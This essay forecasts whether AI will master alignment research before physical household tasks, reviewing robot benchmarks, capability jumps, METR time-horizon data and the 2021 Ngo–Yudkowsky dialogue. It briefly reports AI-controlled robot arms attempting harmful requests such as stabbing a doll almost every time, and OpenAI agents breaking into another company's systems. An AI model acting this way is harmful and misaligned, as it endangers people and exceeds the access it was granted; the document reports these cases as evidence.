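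There are also results from real arms, and they come from an unlikely place. Robocurve, which runs independent robot tests, wanted to know whether models would refuse dangerous requests, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster or a power bank in a pot of water. They mostly didn't refuse, so the test also measured how often they could do what they attempted. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* gives these counts:

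| Model | Kind | Completed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | 60 of 97 | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General-purpose | 34 of 80 | 43% |
| MolmoAct2 | Robot-trained | 6 of 71 | 8% |

The comparison isn't perfectly fair because Fable 5.1 refused every request to stab a doll, so its 80 attempts cover only four of the five tasks. MolmoAct2 may also be a weak example of its kind, since it had completed none of 100 trials in another Robocurve test eight days earlier. Even so, two general-purpose models completed short jobs on real hardware between two-fifths and two-thirds of the time. In July, the best model in Anthropic's study had completed about one in twenty simulated jobs under direct control. The tests differ too much to calculate a rate of improvement, but the change is clearly large.

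Better control software can also greatly improve performance without a better model. In another Robocurve experiment, Astra had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools that let Astra adjust the arm's speed and send several commands without waiting for another model response each time. With these tools, it succeeded in all 10 attempts, the median time fell to 4 minutes, and the average AI processing cost fell from $164.34 to $12.72. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the tools came from work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This is a small example of AI's programming ability making up for its slowness at physical tasks, as one would expect from Soares's argument about removing obstacles.

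Four minutes is still a very long time to stand up three bottles. The task was also short and the arms stayed in one place, so these results don't show whether Astra could find the bottles in an unfamiliar house.

### A humanoid with laundry to do

A test from November is closer to household work. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine models on controlling a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models wrote and ran code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Before each task, a model had five practice episodes and could save notes and programs. It was then tested in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout, and started each one with only its saved files.

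There were ten tasks:

- playing a given melody on a toy piano
- playing a checkmate in one move
- adding a number on an abacus
- carrying a box from a table to a shelf
- putting a dish in a dishwasher
- putting all the laundry from a chair into a washing machine
- fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brings
- pouring water from a kettle through a coffee dripper
- watering every potted plant in the scene
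- walking to a goal without moving any packages

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra's results varied sharply by task. It succeeded in every episode of the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, and every model succeeded in every episode of walking to the goal. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. On the other six, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes, or 35 per cent.

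Gripping was the main weakness. The nine models put five dishes in the rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the machine. Whenever a model got the box onto the shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In a separate trial with a breakable dish, Laurente-Ticong reports that seven of the nine models broke it at least once, even though they had information that it was fragile.

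The pouring task looks the most like making coffee, but it covers only a small part of the job. The kettle already has water in it, and the robot succeeds if it gets at least 150 millilitres through the dripper and spills no more than 5 per cent. A robot in a stranger's kitchen would also have to find the kettle, fill it, switch it on, find the coffee and measure some out.

Recent versions improved quickly. On the test's overall scale, which gives credit for partial progress, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 29.1 and Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, while GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0. But an average can rise without improvement on every task, and the best model overall was still as bad at laundry as the worst.

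### From single tasks to whole jobs

*Robots' Last Exam*, whose first results appeared three days later, tests whole jobs with many steps in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. To prepare a drink, for example, the robot has to fetch the right things, operate the equipment and finish the drink. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that none of the nine models controlling a simulated two-armed robot, the Astribot S1, completed any of the 16 jobs.

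The models also attempted the 16 jobs without a realistic body, controlling grippers that floated freely through the scene and a camera they could put anywhere. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 2 and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 1. Fable had completed none with a realistic body, which suggests that the limits of arms and joints matter a great deal. But it still failed 11 jobs without those limits, so they were not its only difficulty.

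Fable did much better when the designers split the work into separate operations and prepared the starting conditions for each. It then completed 46 of 80. A robot in someone's kitchen has to create those conditions itself by doing the previous step properly.

The result most favourable to AI comes from a real kitchen. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, let GPT Astra direct a physical Unitree G1 in a room it had not seen before, with no training data from that room. The system works in three stages:

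1. The robot explores. Astra chooses where it should go, and the robot records video, depth images and laser scans along the way.
2. Astra uses the recordings to build a virtual copy of the kitchen, so that it can reason about places the robot can't currently see.
3. Someone gives an instruction in ordinary language. Astra carries it out by calling on ready-made skills for walking, picking up, putting down and opening drawers. If a skill fails, Astra learns of the failure and can change its plan.

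In one demonstration, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away cartons of spoiled milk and juice. In another, a person said they had forgotten their medicine. The medicine was out of sight in a drawer, but the robot had recorded where the drawer was, so it went there, took the medicine out and handed it over.

This meets most of the coffee standard, because the kitchen was unfamiliar, the jobs had many dependent steps, and Astra worked out the sequence itself. The virtual copy also gives models a lasting record of the room, which directly addresses the weakness that made them fail in the office hallway. Letting the robot look around first is fair, since a guest who offers to make coffee does the same.

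Two demonstrations are too few to show how often the system would succeed in other kitchens. It also has no skills for pouring, scooping or pressing a switch, so it could collect everything needed for coffee but couldn't make any until someone added those skills. The robot is slow, and the video of it taking an object out of a drawer runs at up to 14 times normal speed.

HomeBody doesn't use a vision-language-action model. Its language model calls the robot's skills directly, and Huh and colleagues built it partly to find out whether robots still need a learned model between the two. Results from one kitchen are too little evidence to settle that, but they suggest that the quickest way to build a coffee-making robot may be to combine a general-purpose planner with a good collection of skills.

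### Robots trained for the work

Robot-trained models are already very reliable at some jobs. In a proof of concept that Google DeepMind announced in November, a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. That is much better than any general-purpose model did with household objects. But a production line is very different from a stranger's kitchen, because the parts and surroundings are known and the same job repeats. GEN-1's box-folding has the same limitation.

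Such models can learn household skills too. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence took on the "Humanoid Olympics", a set of 15 household challenges, and completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The company's robots learned each task from hundreds of teleoperated demonstrations. They inserted a key and spread peanut butter by sight alone, though the man who devised the challenges had expected both tasks to require a sense of force.

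Physical Intelligence argues that written instructions can't replace practice, since telling a robot to pick up a knife is useless if it hasn't already learned how. But nobody can record hundreds of demonstrations in a kitchen the robot has never entered, so these successes are limited evidence about whether a robot could pass the coffee test.

The most relevant number for unfamiliar work is therefore how often a robot succeeds at a task without preparation. In November, the Chinese company X Square Robot tested its model WALL-OSS-1.0 on 312 tasks with real robots, without demonstrations or tuning for any of them. The tasks included handling unknown objects, using tools and coordinating two arms. Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026) reports a success rate of 55.1 per cent.

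That is impressive for work a robot has never practised, but it isn't reliable enough for making coffee. If making coffee took only three tasks of this difficulty, and the robot couldn't retry, it would succeed about one time in six. X Square has also sent cleaning robots into Chinese homes, but they work alongside human cleaners.

An earlier test gave a similar result. Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026) reports that in January Spirit v1.5 scored 50.33 per cent on a test of 30 everyday tasks on real robots, and that no other model reached 50 per cent. The two tests used different tasks and rules, so the five-point difference between their scores doesn't measure how much robots improved in the ten months between them.

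Demonstrations can make all these systems look more capable than they are. In 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the best robot of any shape for each task. It found that developers had tuned most demonstrations to one task and one setting, and that the robots were three to ten times slower than people. The review covered only robots that act on their own, so it excluded most industrial robots, which follow scripts or a remote operator.

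Small differences between places can also stop a robot that works well elsewhere. Understanding Robots describes a Fauna Robotics robot that could walk on almost any surface but failed on one very high-friction carpet. The company's engineers then bought a lot of carpets. Building a robot that can do a job hundreds of times a day for years is also much harder than building one that can do it once, and a greasy kitchen makes it harder still, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*.

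### Where the gap exists today

By August, Claude Opus 4.8 could solve set problems in alignment when a separate system scored its attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model in the same line, could not get one sock into a washing machine in November or complete any job with a simulated robot body. For these models, research came first. The table shows how much that order depends on what the model has to work with. Its last column compares the physical results with the two levels of research AI has reached, which are assisting with research and solving well-scored set problems.

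| What the model has to work with | What AI has done | Unfamiliar place? | Long task? | Does the gap exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control of a humanoid's joints | Never got it up from the floor (Berman and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
| Positions for a real arm's gripper | 60 of 97 short attempts (Tom's Hardware) | No | No | Yes |
| Code, with a separate balance controller | 61 of 100 simulated episodes, but no laundry (Artificial Analysis) | Yes, after practice elsewhere | Mostly not | Yes |
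| Four hours to train its own controller | Some success with a four-legged robot, none at getting a humanoid up (Berman and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, but a month might change the answer |
| Ready-made skills | Tidied a real kitchen and fetched medicine (Huh and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A person's hands | Made coffee, with results from one mistake to outright failure | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

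The entry for ready-made skills is the most likely to change. The gap probably still exists there, because HomeBody cannot pour and WALL-OSS-1.0 fails nearly half of its unfamiliar tasks even when it attempts them one at a time. But nobody has spent a month engineering the best available system and then tested it in a large number of strangers' kitchens, and given HomeBody's results, we shouldn't assume it would fail in most of them.

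When a person acts as its hands, the model only needs to see, explore and give instructions, and the informal coffee trials suggest that some models can already do this in some homes. AI has not reached the highest grade of research, setting the research direction, so there is no gap at that grade under any of these conditions.

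## What do past jumps in AI capability show?

The gap in late 2026 could close within months if the next model were suddenly much better at both research and housework. Some AI abilities have jumped in ways that were hard to predict from earlier models. How likely a jump that covers both is depends on how often AI abilities jump and whether jumps in one domain have come with jumps in others.

### Telling a jump from a trend

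A capability jump is a rise in measured ability that is much faster than its earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a survey of the history of technology, measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a result arrives in 1950 and the old trend would have reached it in 2000, the jump is 50 years. The survey calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of more than 100 years large.

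AI progresses too fast for that scale, but the same method works in months. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the time horizons of leading models on software tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. On the old trend, that doubling would have taken more than six months, so it came about four months early.

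That would be a modest jump, except that METR's range for the 12 hours runs from 5 hours to 66. At 5 hours, Opus 4.6 would be slightly worse than GPT-5.2. At 66 hours, its horizon would be 11 times as long, and the progress would amount to

log₂(11) × 196 days ≈ 678 days,

or about 22 months of progress in two months. The range is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, which left few failures to mark its upper limit. The results also depend more on the analysis as models outgrow the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

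Time horizon is also an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in a model can look like a large jump if it falls within that easier range.

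A jump can also be hard to distinguish from a lasting change in the pace of progress. METR investigated Anthropic this autumn and found that its models' scores on a composite index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. That explanation fails once the company's unreleased models are included. People outside the companies may mistake one pattern for the other, which matters here because a lasting acceleration could shorten a gap even if no single model made a leap.

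### Jumps that come from the scoring

Suppose that a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives a mark only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it scores *p*^10. Now let *p* rise by ten percentage points with each generation of models:

| Generation | Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
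| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

The model improves at a perfectly steady rate, but its score hardly moves for three generations and then gains 65 points in one.

Researchers argued over this effect in the early 2020s. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Multi-step reasoning was one of the usual examples. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from how the abilities were scored. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument, exact-match scores jump, while the probability that a model gives to each correct piece of the answer changes smoothly and predictably.

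The choice of scoring method explains many of the jumps, but probably not all of them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, finds that some jumps remain under smoother scoring. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. The average over many runs then rises gradually, but a single run may jump, and developers usually release a model from a single run.

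For a household robot, a jump in the success rate would matter even if smoother scoring showed gradual progress, because the person waiting for coffee also judges the job as all or nothing. A robot whose grip and aim improve steadily could go from almost never making coffee to usually making it in two or three generations. So although every model scored zero in November on whole jobs with a realistic robot body, we can't infer much from that about how far away success is. The same applies to research problems that count as either solved or unsolved.

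### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts looked for jumps throughout the history of technology, partly to judge how likely they are in AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that among 37 trends, ten events each clearly added more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. *A prior for technological discontinuities* quotes the group's figure that 32 per cent of the trends had at least one such jump.

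That figure is too high to use as it stands. AI Impacts (2015) says it picked trends it thought might contain large jumps, so the result is a "loose upper bound" for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* also gives a separate, much rougher count of big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It supposes that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make 4 in 50, or 8 per cent. Both figures cover the whole recorded history of a trend, so the chance of a large jump in any given few years should be lower.

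The survey also gives slight evidence about whether jumps spread. About 12 of the 37 trends (32 per cent) had jumps, and only ten events caused them, so at least one event must have affected more than one trend. But those trends may be closely related measures of the same machine, so this is only weak evidence that a jump in an AI's mathematical ability would bring a jump in its ability to do laundry.

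Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about how far this history applies to thinking. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares says that abilities probably don't rise smoothly with the quality of thought. Someone who is 90 per cent of the way through designing a tiny machine can't build one with 90 per cent of the effect. Carlsmith gave aircraft as a counterexample, since they flew only hundreds of feet in 1903 and took years to cross the Atlantic. He was more persuaded by Soares's other example, that 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers can achieve things that a million hours by six-year-olds can't.

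Each example seems to fit a different kind of work. A clumsy coffee robot is like an early aeroplane, since it can spill some, take half an hour and still recognisably make coffee. Setting a research direction is more like the example of the engineers and the six-year-olds, because a thousand weak ideas may not add up to one good one. If so, we should expect the more dramatic change in the highest grade of research, and past scores would be little help in predicting it.

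### One game at a time, or everything in the library

Game-playing programs are the clearest case of a jump in one ability that did not extend to others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) lists 1997 as the year computers became superhuman at chess, 2016 for Go, and between 2017 and 2019 for poker. Superhuman play came nearly two decades later in Go than in chess, although both are board games with fixed rules and no hidden information. Go programs still play far better than people in 2026, but their skill at Go has not given them any other abilities.

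METR also cites researcher Tamay Besiroglu's remark that chess engines plausibly have time horizons of years, meaning that a skilled person might need years to find moves as good as theirs. A system can therefore do something that would take a person an extremely long time without having any general ability to carry out long tasks. This counts against the idea that success at long tasks always comes from one broad skill. It is weak evidence about modern systems, though, because a program trained only on Go, for example, has no opportunity to learn anything else.

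Language models learned translation, programming, arithmetic and a good deal of common sense together by learning to predict text. In their 2021 dialogue, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 was evidence against Robin Hanson's view. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson had expected developers to train separately for many domains. Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 was simpler in design and more general than even he had argued for. He also admitted that Codex, then an OpenAI model for writing programs, had shown that the skills of multiplying 27 by 18 and finding the area of a rectangle with those sides are very close, though he was tempted to say that a shallow model might learn the first without the second.

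Robotics has begun to follow the same path. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes how the Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained robot model, adapted to each task, with models trained on one task each. Across 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, the broad model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly every task. The hardest tasks still required recordings of the task itself.

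These cases suggest that a jump in capability covers roughly the same range of tasks as the training did. If so, a language model should improve at chemistry and law together, because its training text covers both, but should gain little manual skill. GPT-6 Astra's success with robot arms this autumn is a partial exception, since roboticists did not expect it from a general-purpose model. But Astra was weakest at precise handling, the part of the job that text describes worst.

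### From under 1 per cent to 70 in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules and aim of small, unfamiliar game worlds by trial and error, without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every world and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up.

The test was new in March, so we have no earlier trend to tell us how many months early the result came. The score also depends on the set-up used with the model. The same GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. Similarly, better control tools doubled GPT-6 Astra's success at standing bottles upright.

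The jump is relevant to kitchens because exploring an unfamiliar place was one of the things that went badly in the London flat. If exploring were the main obstacle, robots should have improved sharply at the same time. GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a simulated humanoid much better than GPT-6 Astra had, but it still got no laundry into the machine. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up, more than GPT-6.2 Astra, but completed fewer of the humanoid tasks. If skill at exploring carried over strongly to robot work, we would expect the model with the higher ARC-AGI-3 score to complete more of the humanoid tasks too, though two models are too few for a firm conclusion.

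### The long wait for self-driving cars

Driving is a physical skill that AI demonstrated impressively long before it could provide dependable service. METR notes that Waymo, a self-driving car company, has claimed thousands of miles between human interventions since 2017, long before it earned much money. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities.

A little arithmetic shows why the wait can be so long. Suppose that serious mistakes arrive at random at a constant rate, and that a car has an even chance of driving for an hour without one. The distance it can cover with 99 per cent reliability is shorter by a factor of

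ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 69,

which leaves about 52 seconds. An hour-long video of faultless driving is therefore easy to make with a car that nobody should trust for a minute. The remaining mistakes also come from ever rarer situations, so engineers have to drive further to find each one.

METR used drivers' records to estimate how far Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, went before the driver had to take over. That distance doubled about every 20 months. A tenfold improvement takes 3.3 doublings, or five and a half years at that rate, compared with 13 months for a skill that doubles every four months. METR warns that drivers may use the software only where they expect it to work, and that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the estimate is a poor measure of the best driving AI.

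Other physical skills have also advanced more slowly than driving and navigation. Rivière and Denain found that by February 2026, autonomous robots were delivering food in several cities, while most robots that handle objects were still confined to laboratories. The main exception was picking goods in warehouses, where roboticists put reliability above 99 per cent.

Making coffee should be easier to automate than driving in one respect, because mistakes are usually less serious. A robot can pick up a spoon it drops, but a driving error can kill someone, so a robot could pass a coffee test at a level of reliability that would be unacceptable on the road. The history of self-driving is therefore a better guide to when people will have a household robot they can leave unattended than to when a robot will first be able to make coffee in most unfamiliar kitchens.

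### The theorem-prover Yudkowsky allowed for

In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed an imaginary AI that proves theorems. Ngo thought developers might train it by having one system set problems for another to solve. He expected it could become far better than human mathematicians without acquiring any goals about the real world.

Yudkowsky allowed that a superhuman theorem prover without agency would plausibly be much easier to build, though he added that he might be wrong. If saving the world took only a proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, he would try to build a "shallow mind". It would learn a vast number of simple proof patterns by playing against itself and make up for its lack of depth by searching very far. People prove theorems by setting themselves smaller goals, so the system would need an outer program to direct the search,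 as DeepMind's game-playing AlphaZero has, but that program might not have to reflect on itself.

Ngo had in mind an AI that understood mathematics better than people do but perhaps understood nothing else. He also treated alignment as a particularly hard scientific problem. Yudkowsky replied that it was "totally not" one, except in the sense that it has science in it.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. That is over 34 years of progress at the earlier rate, which makes it at least a moderate jump on AI Impacts' scale. But the count has the same weakness as the ten-digit test. Each problem is either open or closed, so the models' underlying ability may have risen more smoothly than the count did.

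The systems whose makers have described them do not appear to have been shallow provers, relying on memorised patterns and a long search. Google DeepMind used a team of agents, running on an internal version of Gemini 4 and guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, to prove a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns the statistics of certain objects in number theory. The start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, with a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day of its run. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, contains a completely new construction.

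Parts of the 2021 picture came true. An outer system often organises the work, the proof checker Lean has confirmed several of the results, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has driven much of the progress in mathematics and code. But the solver inside the outer system was a broadly trained model with many skills besides mathematics.

This mostly supports Yudkowsky's view of what would happen first. He said that AI developers were likely to reach strong abilities by methods that also produced other strong abilities, but he never said that a narrow prover was impossible. The Gemini and Claude families fit that description, since they write software and direct robots as well as prove theorems. They also have agency. They can work towards a goal for days, and some of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July.

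The evidence favors Ngo more on how uneven abilities can be. Models that can settle famous conjectures have not become equally good at everything else, and they have not taken over the world. Ngo had also said he would be less hopeful if language models had needed training in complex environments before they could reason. The outcome was mixed, since GPT-3 could reason a little after learning only from text, but the large gains in mathematics came after developers added reinforcement learning.

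The evidence on physical skill doesn't give either man much support. Yudkowsky had suggested that reasoning about theorems might carry over to chipping handaxes. The models behind the autumn's proofs control robots better than their predecessors, as he would expect, but they also trained on images, programs and much else. Testing whether the mathematics helped would require a system trained on mathematics alone.

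### How far behind are physical and visual tasks?

The best comparison across domains is still METR's from July 2025. METR used existing test results to estimate time horizons in several fields, with a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* for a model whose horizon is *h*:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β* × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The number *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and METR used about 0.6 where it lacked the data to estimate *β*.

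| Domain | Time horizon, mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Estimated from distance between driver takeovers | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful figure | No meaningful figure |

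An experienced person might need about seven minutes to make coffee. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would succeed at a task of that length 91 per cent of the time, while a model with a horizon 50 times shorter, or two minutes, would succeed 25 per cent of the time. These figures illustrate the curve and are not estimates for any real robot.

Computer use was improving about as fast as programming and was roughly two years behind it. In most of the failures that researchers examined in one test, the model made a sound plan but clicked in the wrong place, which closely resembles a robot arm reaching for the right object and missing it. Misplaced clicks can't fully explain the poor results, though, because models also did badly on a test that gave them the structure of each web page as text.

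Vision was also uneven. Models could answer well over half of the questions about hour-long videos, and video length had little effect on their scores. They seemed much better at recognising what was in a picture than at acting precisely on one point in it. This fits the later tests with a robot arm, where exact information about a single point helped far more than a richer image did.

METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but it warned that it had too few domains with short time horizons to know whether those domains would catch up or stagnate. Its data barely covered robots handling objects. METR had overall scores for RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, but wanted results for individual tasks to test whether longer tasks were harder for AI.

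METR's later work has mostly moved towards research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve exponentially on some work but remained weaker on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

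Those two tasks are unusually close to alignment research, and the jump in mathematics did not fully carry over even to this neighbouring intellectual work. But METR considers Claude Opus 5.5's work in designing tests "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were clearly below it. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

*Think Fast* (2026), another successor, is more relevant to robots, though it doesn't test any. It measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. A model controlling a moving body in real time would have to work this way. The time horizons for such work double about once a year, ranging from 246 to 387 days across domains, although some domains contain only a few tests. The fastest published gains, which double horizons every few months, come from models that have time to think. A robot that needs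 to make quick decisions may benefit from those gains much less than a mathematician does.

### How much a few cases can tell us

Chess, Go, language models, ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematical proofs are closer to two separate jumps than five. The chess and Go programs share one basic approach, and the other three all come from a single line of broadly trained models, which rival companies build in similar ways from similar data. Self-driving cars have a separate history, but they improved slowly rather than in a jump.

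None of these jumps has yet made AI reliable at handling household objects. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of an event from a short run of outcomes. After *n* cases without the event, it gives a chance of 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) that the next case will bring it. If the past jumps count as two independent cases, the chance that the next jump brings reliable handling is 25 per cent, and if they count as five, it is 14 per cent. The rule assumes that the next jump will resemble the previous ones, so these estimates mainly show that a short history can't rule out much.

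Past jumps moderately support the view that AI will solve research problems with reliable checks before it can do simple, long physical tasks, because the jumps have tended to come in work that developers can describe in text and score automatically. They give much less support to the view that AI will set the direction of alignment research first, since judgement, like physical skill, has lagged behind mathematics. They are least informative about models trained on text, code and large amounts of recorded movement together. If jumps extend to everything a model is trained on, a jump in one of these models could improve its physical skills as well.

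## How long could the gap last?

### Yudkowsky's five years

In 2021, Yudkowsky gave Ngo a forecast for a related interval. He expected the world to spend less than five years with artificial general intelligence (AGI) of roughly human ability before anyone running such a system could destroy the world by "cranking it up". He added that he was less sure of this than of some other things, and that he might be surprised.

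When Ngo asked what "cranking it up" meant, Yudkowsky said it meant running the same program for more steps on more processors. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero works this way, since it can search further ahead when it has more computing power. As Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed, GPT-3 could not be cranked up like this, which was one reason Yudkowsky doubted that the first AGI would look much like it. If a human-level system can be, somebody can make it much stronger by buying more processors, without waiting for a new discovery.

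Language models have since gained a similar control, because reasoning models usually do better when they have longer to think. This is much less useful for a robot in a kitchen. A model that thinks for a minute before each command may choose better movements, but it slows the robot down, and it can't work out how slippery a mug is just by thinking longer.

The gap runs from when AI can do a stated grade of research to when it can do simple, long physical tasks, so it differs from Yudkowsky's interval. AI began solving well-scored alignment problems in 2026, while it was still worse than people at many other things, so at that grade the gap may have opened before his interval did. The gap could also outlast the interval, although on Yudkowsky's view there might be no people left by then.

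He gave more than half his probability to scenarios in which caution, rather than a lack of ability, kept self-driving cars off the market. In those scenarios the gap in ability lasts only as long as it takes to build a prototype, so his remark about the cars is not a forecast of a long gap. He also described scenarios in which limited AI learned to drive long before AGI became dangerous, and today's driverless taxis are closer to these scenarios.

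### Research that improves robots

An AI that is good at research can shorten the gap by working on robots. It can write control software, design simulations and train policies. This sort of work produced the control tools that doubled GPT-6 Astra's success at standing bottles upright. The AI can also speed up AI development in general, which would improve the models that direct robots even if the work wasn't aimed at robotics.

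There is good evidence that the general speed-up has begun. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI probably explains most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Zvi notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

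Researchers differ in their estimates of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) cites one estimate of about fourfold, from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, and another of about twofold, from a METR study, and says both sources recommend a great deal of caution. METR also warns that agents may do well on textbook AI training problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use.

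Pretraining loss provides a different kind of evidence. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

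To see how much difference this makes, take a model with a loss of 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Reaching 0.70 would take

0.06 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 2.7 years

at the old rate, and

0.06 ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.38 years,

or less than five months, at the new one. OpenAI expects new abilities to appear at around 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

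This is weaker evidence for a short gap than it looks. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi mentions that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. He also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Zvi doubts this, though OpenAI admits that the test sample is small.

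Loss also leaves out the effects of later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. A model that predicts OpenAI's code unusually well may therefore still be bad at physical tasks such as picking up a sock.

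Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13, he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expected it to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

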